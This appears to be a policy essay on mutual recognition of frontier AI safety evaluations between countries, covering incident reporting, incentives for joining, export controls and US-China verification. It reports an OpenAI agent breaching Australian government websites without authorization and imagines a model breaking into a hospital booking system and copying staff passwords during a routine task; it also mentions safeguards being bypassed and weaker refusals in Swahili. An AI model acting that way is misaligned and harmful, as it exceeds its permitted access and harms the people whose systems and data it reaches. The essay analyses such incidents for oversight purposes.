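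A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the delay only partly. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August. That is 26 days sooner, less than a third of the 83 days between the breach and the email. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts on discovery doesn't shorten that period. It may even give developers a reason not to look for breaches, so governments should also ask how developers monitor their agents. Gibson reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and restricted its models' access to networks.

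Recognising another country's evaluations would not have prevented the breach either. The agent was an experimental model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the company never intended to release it. Australia would have learned nothing about it from an agreement that covered only released models. Information-sharing duties should therefore cover internal models too, at least when they affect computers or people in a partner country.

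*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have told the government promptly. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help work out how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. The offer is welcome, but Australia would again be relying on the company's goodwill unless it made reporting compulsory.

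The Australian government's proposals would require frontier developers to report incidents to officials and have third parties evaluate their models, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. They would also create a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The details are unsettled. A separate review only asks officials to consider time limits for reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

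Requiring developers to report incidents directly is better than waiting for a foreign government to pass on the information. But a small country may struggle to enforce that requirement against a company with no staff or property there, so a partner's promise to share incident reports could be one of the most valuable parts of a recognition agreement.

### A case with two countries

Suppose Country A's institute tests a model in March on a closed network, where it can run code but cannot use the internet. The institute concludes that the model's hacking ability is acceptable, and Country B accepts the report instead of running its own tests. In June, the developer gives the same model a web browser and lets it log in to customers' accounts. A company in Country B then asks the model to collect some prices, and the model breaks into a hospital's booking system and copies staff passwords.

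The developer should have told both governments about the new tools before adding them. Because the tools let the model act on outside computers, A's report no longer covered the whole service. B could have kept accepting the report for the version without the tools while waiting for a new evaluation.

The developer should tell B about the break-in within a day of discovering it, using an emergency contact that someone checks at all hours. It should tell A at the same time and correct the report as it learns more. A then has to warn every other country that accepted its evaluation, and should also share its own estimate of the danger, since the FAA's forecast of further 737 MAX crashes became public only a year later. B should send A the hospital's logs, without patients' details, so that A's testers can find out what happened.

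B can use the emergency clause to block the new tools at once, without first proving that A did anything wrong. It may also order the developer to preserve its records and warn customers. If the hospital is still at risk, B could block the whole service until it knows whether the older version is safe.

Whether B should keep recognising A's evaluations depends on what went wrong.

| What the investigation finds | What B should do about recognition |
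|---|---|
| The developer added the tools without telling anyone | Keep recognising A's evaluations, but penalise the developer and stop accepting reports on its models until it discloses its changes |
| A knew about the tools but did not retest the model | Stop relying on A to decide which changes need a new test, and check its other recent decisions |
| The model could have broken in without the tools, and A's test missed it | Suspend recognition of A's hacking tests and repeat a sample of them |

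Investigators could tell these apart by building a copy of the booking system and letting both versions of the model attack it. If the new version gets in on 9 of 20 attempts and the old one never does, the tools probably made the difference. If the old version gets in 8 times, A's evaluation probably missed something. Zero successes in 20 attempts would not prove the old version harmless, because a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

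If A's hacking tests were at fault, B could still accept A's tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, unless they had the same weakness. Suspending recognition of only the faulty tests would be less disruptive than ending the agreement, so B would be more willing to do it and A would have more reason to take the threat seriously. B could restore recognition once A had corrected its methods and repeated the test with B's experts watching, this time finding the ability it had missed.

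## What would persuade countries to join

Drug recognition schemes work partly because many countries make medicines for export and want other regulators to accept their inspections. Hardly any countries export frontier AI models. Most governments that joined an AI scheme would be accepting other countries' evaluations without having developers of their own who would benefit, so they would need some other reason to join.

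### Few exporters, many importers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 places, including the European Union, that have influence as markets or rule-makers but no frontier developer. By its estimates, no company based in them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models, but below that threshold. The United States has at least five frontier developers, counting only those that have agreed to let CAISI test their models, and China has several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

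If all 20 joined a scheme with the United States and China, the 22 members would form 231 pairs. Both members would have frontier developers in only one pair, the United States and China. One member would have them in 40 pairs, and neither would in the other 190.

A lack of domestic developers is less of an obstacle for AI than a lack of factories would be for drugs. Drug inspectors have to visit the factory, but an AI safety institute in any country can test a model if the developer gives it access. Britain's institute built its reputation largely by testing American models. A country without developers can therefore still produce evaluations that others want, if its testers are good enough.

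The more serious problem is that there is little required testing for recognition to replace. Schwab and colleagues examined policies on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and 16 of the 20 jurisdictions have policies in at least three of these four areas. But only 22% of the provisions are legally binding, and none outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

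Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample for companies that supply models. If several countries like these made evaluations compulsory, American developers would want a single test that satisfied all of them, and would have a reason to press the US government for an institute that foreign governments trust. Mutual recognition might then do more to raise standards in the United States than in the countries that import American models.

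### Five possible rewards

Governments could offer several rewards for joining, but different people control them.

| Reward | Who controls it | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compliance costs | Governments that require evaluations, mainly in the EU | Developers | Few governments require evaluations |
| Earlier access to models | Developers and the US government | AI institutes and people who defend computer networks | Either can withdraw it |
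| Advanced chips | Mainly the US government | Countries building large data centres | Access may depend on diplomacy |
| Government contracts | Each government that buys AI | Developers whose models pass | Small governments buy little |
| A say in the rules | Existing members | Countries with experts to send | A seat may bring little influence |

Compliance costs may matter less for AI than they did for data protection. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their systems and saw no point in keeping a weaker version elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write full risk assessments only for European customers. Others reply that many measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, so signatories will apply them worldwide. Both could be right, since better safeguards would reach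 other countries automatically while the paperwork might not.

Mutual recognition could help an importing country by giving it access to developers' safety reports. Once a developer has written a full report for EU regulators, it can send Chile a copy at almost no cost. Chile would get better information than it could produce by itself. But it could read the report and do nothing more, so this benefit does not discourage free-riding.

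Government contracts are the one reward that a country without developers fully controls. Such a country could buy only models that a recognised institute had tested. Governments already use purchasing to pressure AI companies. Shortly before a conference in November 2026, the US government told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). That order excluded DeepSeek altogether, whereas a government that wanted better testing would have to let any developer qualify by passing the evaluation. Several small governments would need to adopt the same rule before a large developer took much notice.

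Countries are already being offered a say in the rules. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The signatories included Sierra Leone and Bahrain as well as Britain, France and Japan, but not the United States or China.

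The declaration also calls for compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This refers to recognising standards, not another country's test results. Signing required very little of the governments, so it is weak evidence that they would take on the burden of better oversight. Still, standardised reports would make foreign evaluations much easier to compare and eventually to recognise.

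### Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

Some researchers propose making trade depend on good oversight, which would be a much larger reward for joining. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

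To keep its own certificate, a country might have to put these restrictions into its law. Members of an agreement are often reluctant to punish each other, but a member that refused to enforce these restrictions would risk facing them itself.

National regulators would deal with the developers in their own countries, so foreign officials would not need to see trade secrets. The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of governments that lacked the staff. Trager and colleagues expect this to make membership cheap for developing countries, but many of those countries have no frontier developers to monitor. They would benefit more from help checking the models they import.

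The main objection is that importing countries could hardly carry out the threat against the United States. If the United States failed to qualify, certified countries would have to ban products made with American AI, including software that their banks and hospitals use. They would be tempted to certify it regardless of the quality of its oversight, and the certificate would then mean very little. Customs officials would also struggle to find out which AI model had helped design a car or write a program.

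The threat would be more credible against a small country that tried to attract developers with weak rules, because its trading partners could refuse its products without giving up most of the world's best models. The plan might stop standards from falling in new places even if it could not raise them in the countries that already lead in AI.

Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that countries must first agree on minimum standards, and that some might use the organisation for political ends or to obtain developers' technology. They suggest that a smaller group of countries could start and admit others later.

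In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes restricting access to chips instead of trade in general. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. This would be easier to enforce because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making such chips, whereas each item on the list that governments use to control nuclear exports has six to 59 manufacturers.

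Belfield's plan assumes that developers will keep needing huge numbers of advanced chips to build frontier models. A country that doesn't plan to build such models might still want the chips to run existing ones for its businesses. But it would improve its oversight to get them only if access depended on good oversight. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the two countries' leaders met in November 2026. If access depends on alliances and rivalries, a better AI institute will do little to help a country get chips.

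### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies that would freely share chips and the machines that make them, while denying both to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, so that developers could meet them more easily and regulators could learn from each other. They would also reject the use of AI for repression and defend each other against attacks that use it.

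The coalition would begin with countries that already share its values, then admit others prepared to meet its standards. Amodei wants joining to become steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less so, and hopes that the whole world will eventually join. For domestic law, he favours compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. If the coalition made such testing a condition of entry, countries would have a strong reason to build the oversight that most now lack.

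The main objection is that the coalition would judge countries on much more than their testing. A government with excellent evaluators might stay outside because of its political system or its relations with China, while a close ally with poor evaluators might get in easily. Amodei's concern about repressive governments having AI is reasonable, but mixing it with safety standards weakens the reward for good testing. The plan would also leave out China, at least at first, although Chinese developers make many of the most capable models outside the United States.

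Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals could not get chips, so Amodei is not a neutral judge of this plan. But governments are also interested in parts of it. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement is about supply and does not seem to require any member to test models.

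### The June 2026 shutdown

Plans that offer access to American technology assume that the US government will keep providing it. On Friday 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days, until Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June.

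Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary about it. The government acted within about a day. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on a law about exports, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic in March, which led some to suspect retaliation. He argues that the government needed a fair process whatever its motive.

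Good oversight gained Britain nothing, which is worrying for other countries. Britain has more than 100 technical staff testing AI, but its public lost access to the models just as people did in countries that test nothing. In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute as well. A government deciding whether to fund an institute could not count on getting early access in return.

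Even a reliable partner sometimes needs to stop a dangerous model quickly, and other countries would want the United States to be able to do so. But they could reasonably ask for a predictable procedure. An agreement could require written reasons for stopping a model and let partner institutes keep testing it while the public could not use it. Under such an agreement, British testers might have tried to reproduce Amazon's finding in June, which would have given Washington a second opinion before it kept the models offline for weeks.

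Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of AI models, with limited emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. An agency governed by statute could make more credible promises than officials who can change policy by letter. Until such an agency exists, some governments may prefer open models, including Chinese ones, because nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. The shutdown therefore made access to American models less valuable as a reward for joining.

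### What a country without developers could offer

A joining country would need a few people who could read a foreign evaluation closely and tell whether it covered the model sold at home, an emergency contact for incidents, and the legal power to restrict a dangerous model. It would not need to copy the British institute.

A mutual recognition scheme could require each member's evaluation body to have the power to act on its findings. That would be a real improvement, because Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body responsible for evaluation in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked this power. Countries could meet the requirement by passing a law, which costs far less than running a laboratory.

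Many countries would need help with the technical work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, which runs China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen, used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for attacking and auditing AI systems to find weaknesses, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. High-income countries did best overall. The three poorest countries in the sample did about as well as the eight middle-income countries above them, but three is too few to say much about poor countries in general.

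Testing in local languages could be a valuable contribution. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in Swahili, ten times as many succeed in Swahili, and a criminal anywhere could translate a request into Swahili and the answer back into English. A Kenyan institute that found this weakness would help protect Americans as well as Kenyans. Even with more computers, the American institute would need fluent Swahili speakers to judge the answers.

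Such tests cost less than a full evaluation, and Kenya already belongs to the international network of AI institutes. But showing that a model's safeguards fail in Swahili does not show how dangerous the model would be without them. An institute would also have to keep finding new weaknesses as developers fixed the old ones.

Countries could also contribute by monitoring models in use. An importing country can often see things that the developer and its home government cannot. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, the Australian authorities held the server's records. A country that reliably reports such incidents gives its partners evidence about how a model behaves outside a test. Similarly, countries that make few medicines can still report side effects to WHO's database.

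A small institute might do best by specialising. A country with a strong telecoms industry could learn to test whether models can attack phone networks, and other members could recognise its results only for that danger. Ten institutes that each did one type of test well could together cover more than ten weak ones that each tried to do everything. Each would still depend on the others for most tests, but it wouldn't be free-riding if it did its share.

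Specialist teams are fragile. If four people run a country's only useful test and two leave for better-paid jobs at a developer, the country may have little left to offer. Neighbouring countries could reduce this risk by sharing an institute, as Caribbean states share a drug regulator. Richer members could train testers and pay for their access to computers. The World Internet Conference recommends cheap public tools, materials in local languages and long-term technical support.

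### What the United States and China have agreed

Mutual recognition is hardest between rivals, because each may suspect the other of hiding results or looking for secrets. But a scheme would need both the United States and China to cover the most capable models, since most of them are American and some are Chinese.

The United States and China agreed to discuss AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, they announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is probably harmless, since President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

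BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The US government said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Nothing reported from the talks commits either country to test models for the other or to accept the other's test results.

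Even willing officials would have trouble organising such an exchange. The United States and China compete over chips, commercial AI and military uses, so worries about intentions, access, verification and security could disrupt any talks on AI safety, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI and the National Security Agency also split responsibility on the American side. China's counterpart to the AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not belong to the international network. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) consider the association's creation pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expect it to face substantial difficulties at home and abroad.

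### Checking promises without sharing secrets

Rival countries could start by verifying each other's promises instead of accepting each other's evaluations. An evaluation measures what a model can do, so a useful report may reveal a lot about the model. Verification has a narrower purpose, such as checking whether a country has kept a promise not to train models above a certain size.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), American, Chinese and other researchers jointly examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They then discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Some methods are more mature than others, and the researchers say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

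Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip did not respond in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing. This could help check a limit on training, but it would not show whether a model was dangerous.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh the risks of working together on different kinds of research. Joint work might make everyone's models more capable, help one rival catch up with the other, expose national secrets, or let one side hide a weakness in software that both use. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation, while tests involving chemical, biological or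 nuclear weapons could reveal sensitive information.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. A test of whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop might be similar, because both governments would want to know the result and the test need not teach anyone how to build a weapon.

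Tests of a model's hacking ability are harder to share, because the details could help an attacker. The two sides could compare how they score and report such tests without exchanging the tasks. For biological weapons, they might share only a warning that a particular model had crossed an agreed threshold. The warning would help in an emergency but would not give the other side enough evidence to recognise the evaluation.

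IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before AI research becomes largely automated. It also recommends that countries with AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification. This could give smaller countries another role, since rivals might accept an inspector from a third country more readily than one from the other side.

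### Chinese proposals for mutual recognition

The World Internet Conference is one of the few organisations to directly propose mutual recognition of AI evaluation results. It suggests countries start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends exploring links between audits and certificates from different countries. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

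The proposal is right to start with joint evaluations, because the international network's exercises showed that small differences in method can easily change a score. But it does not explain how countries would test each other's evaluators or what would make them suspend recognition. It comes from a group of mostly Chinese experts with some foreign contributors, including a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, and does not represent any government's position. China does not appear to have offered to accept foreign evaluations in place of its own.

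China's government has put more effort into building a separate organisation. In July 2026, it launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* describes the organisation as aimed squarely at the Global South. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) had called for a system centred on the United Nations and objected to export controls and "technological blockades". That objection is understandable from a Chinese organisation, and it will also appeal to other countries that fear losing access to American chips or models.

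Competition between American-led and Chinese-led groups could weaken standards. If the American-led group offered chips in return for strict testing and the Chinese-led group offered open models and training without that condition, a government that wanted to spend little on oversight would probably join the Chinese-led group. The American-led group might then relax its own conditions to compete. To prevent this, both groups could adopt the same minimum testing requirements, even if they disagreed about trade and military matters. China followed common technical rules when it joined ICH, although other drug regulators remained free to reject its trial data.

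The two countries could most easily begin with open models. American testers can already download Chinese open models and evaluate them without asking the developer. If both countries' institutes tested the same open model and exchanged their full records, they could find out how closely their methods agreed without giving each other access to closed models.
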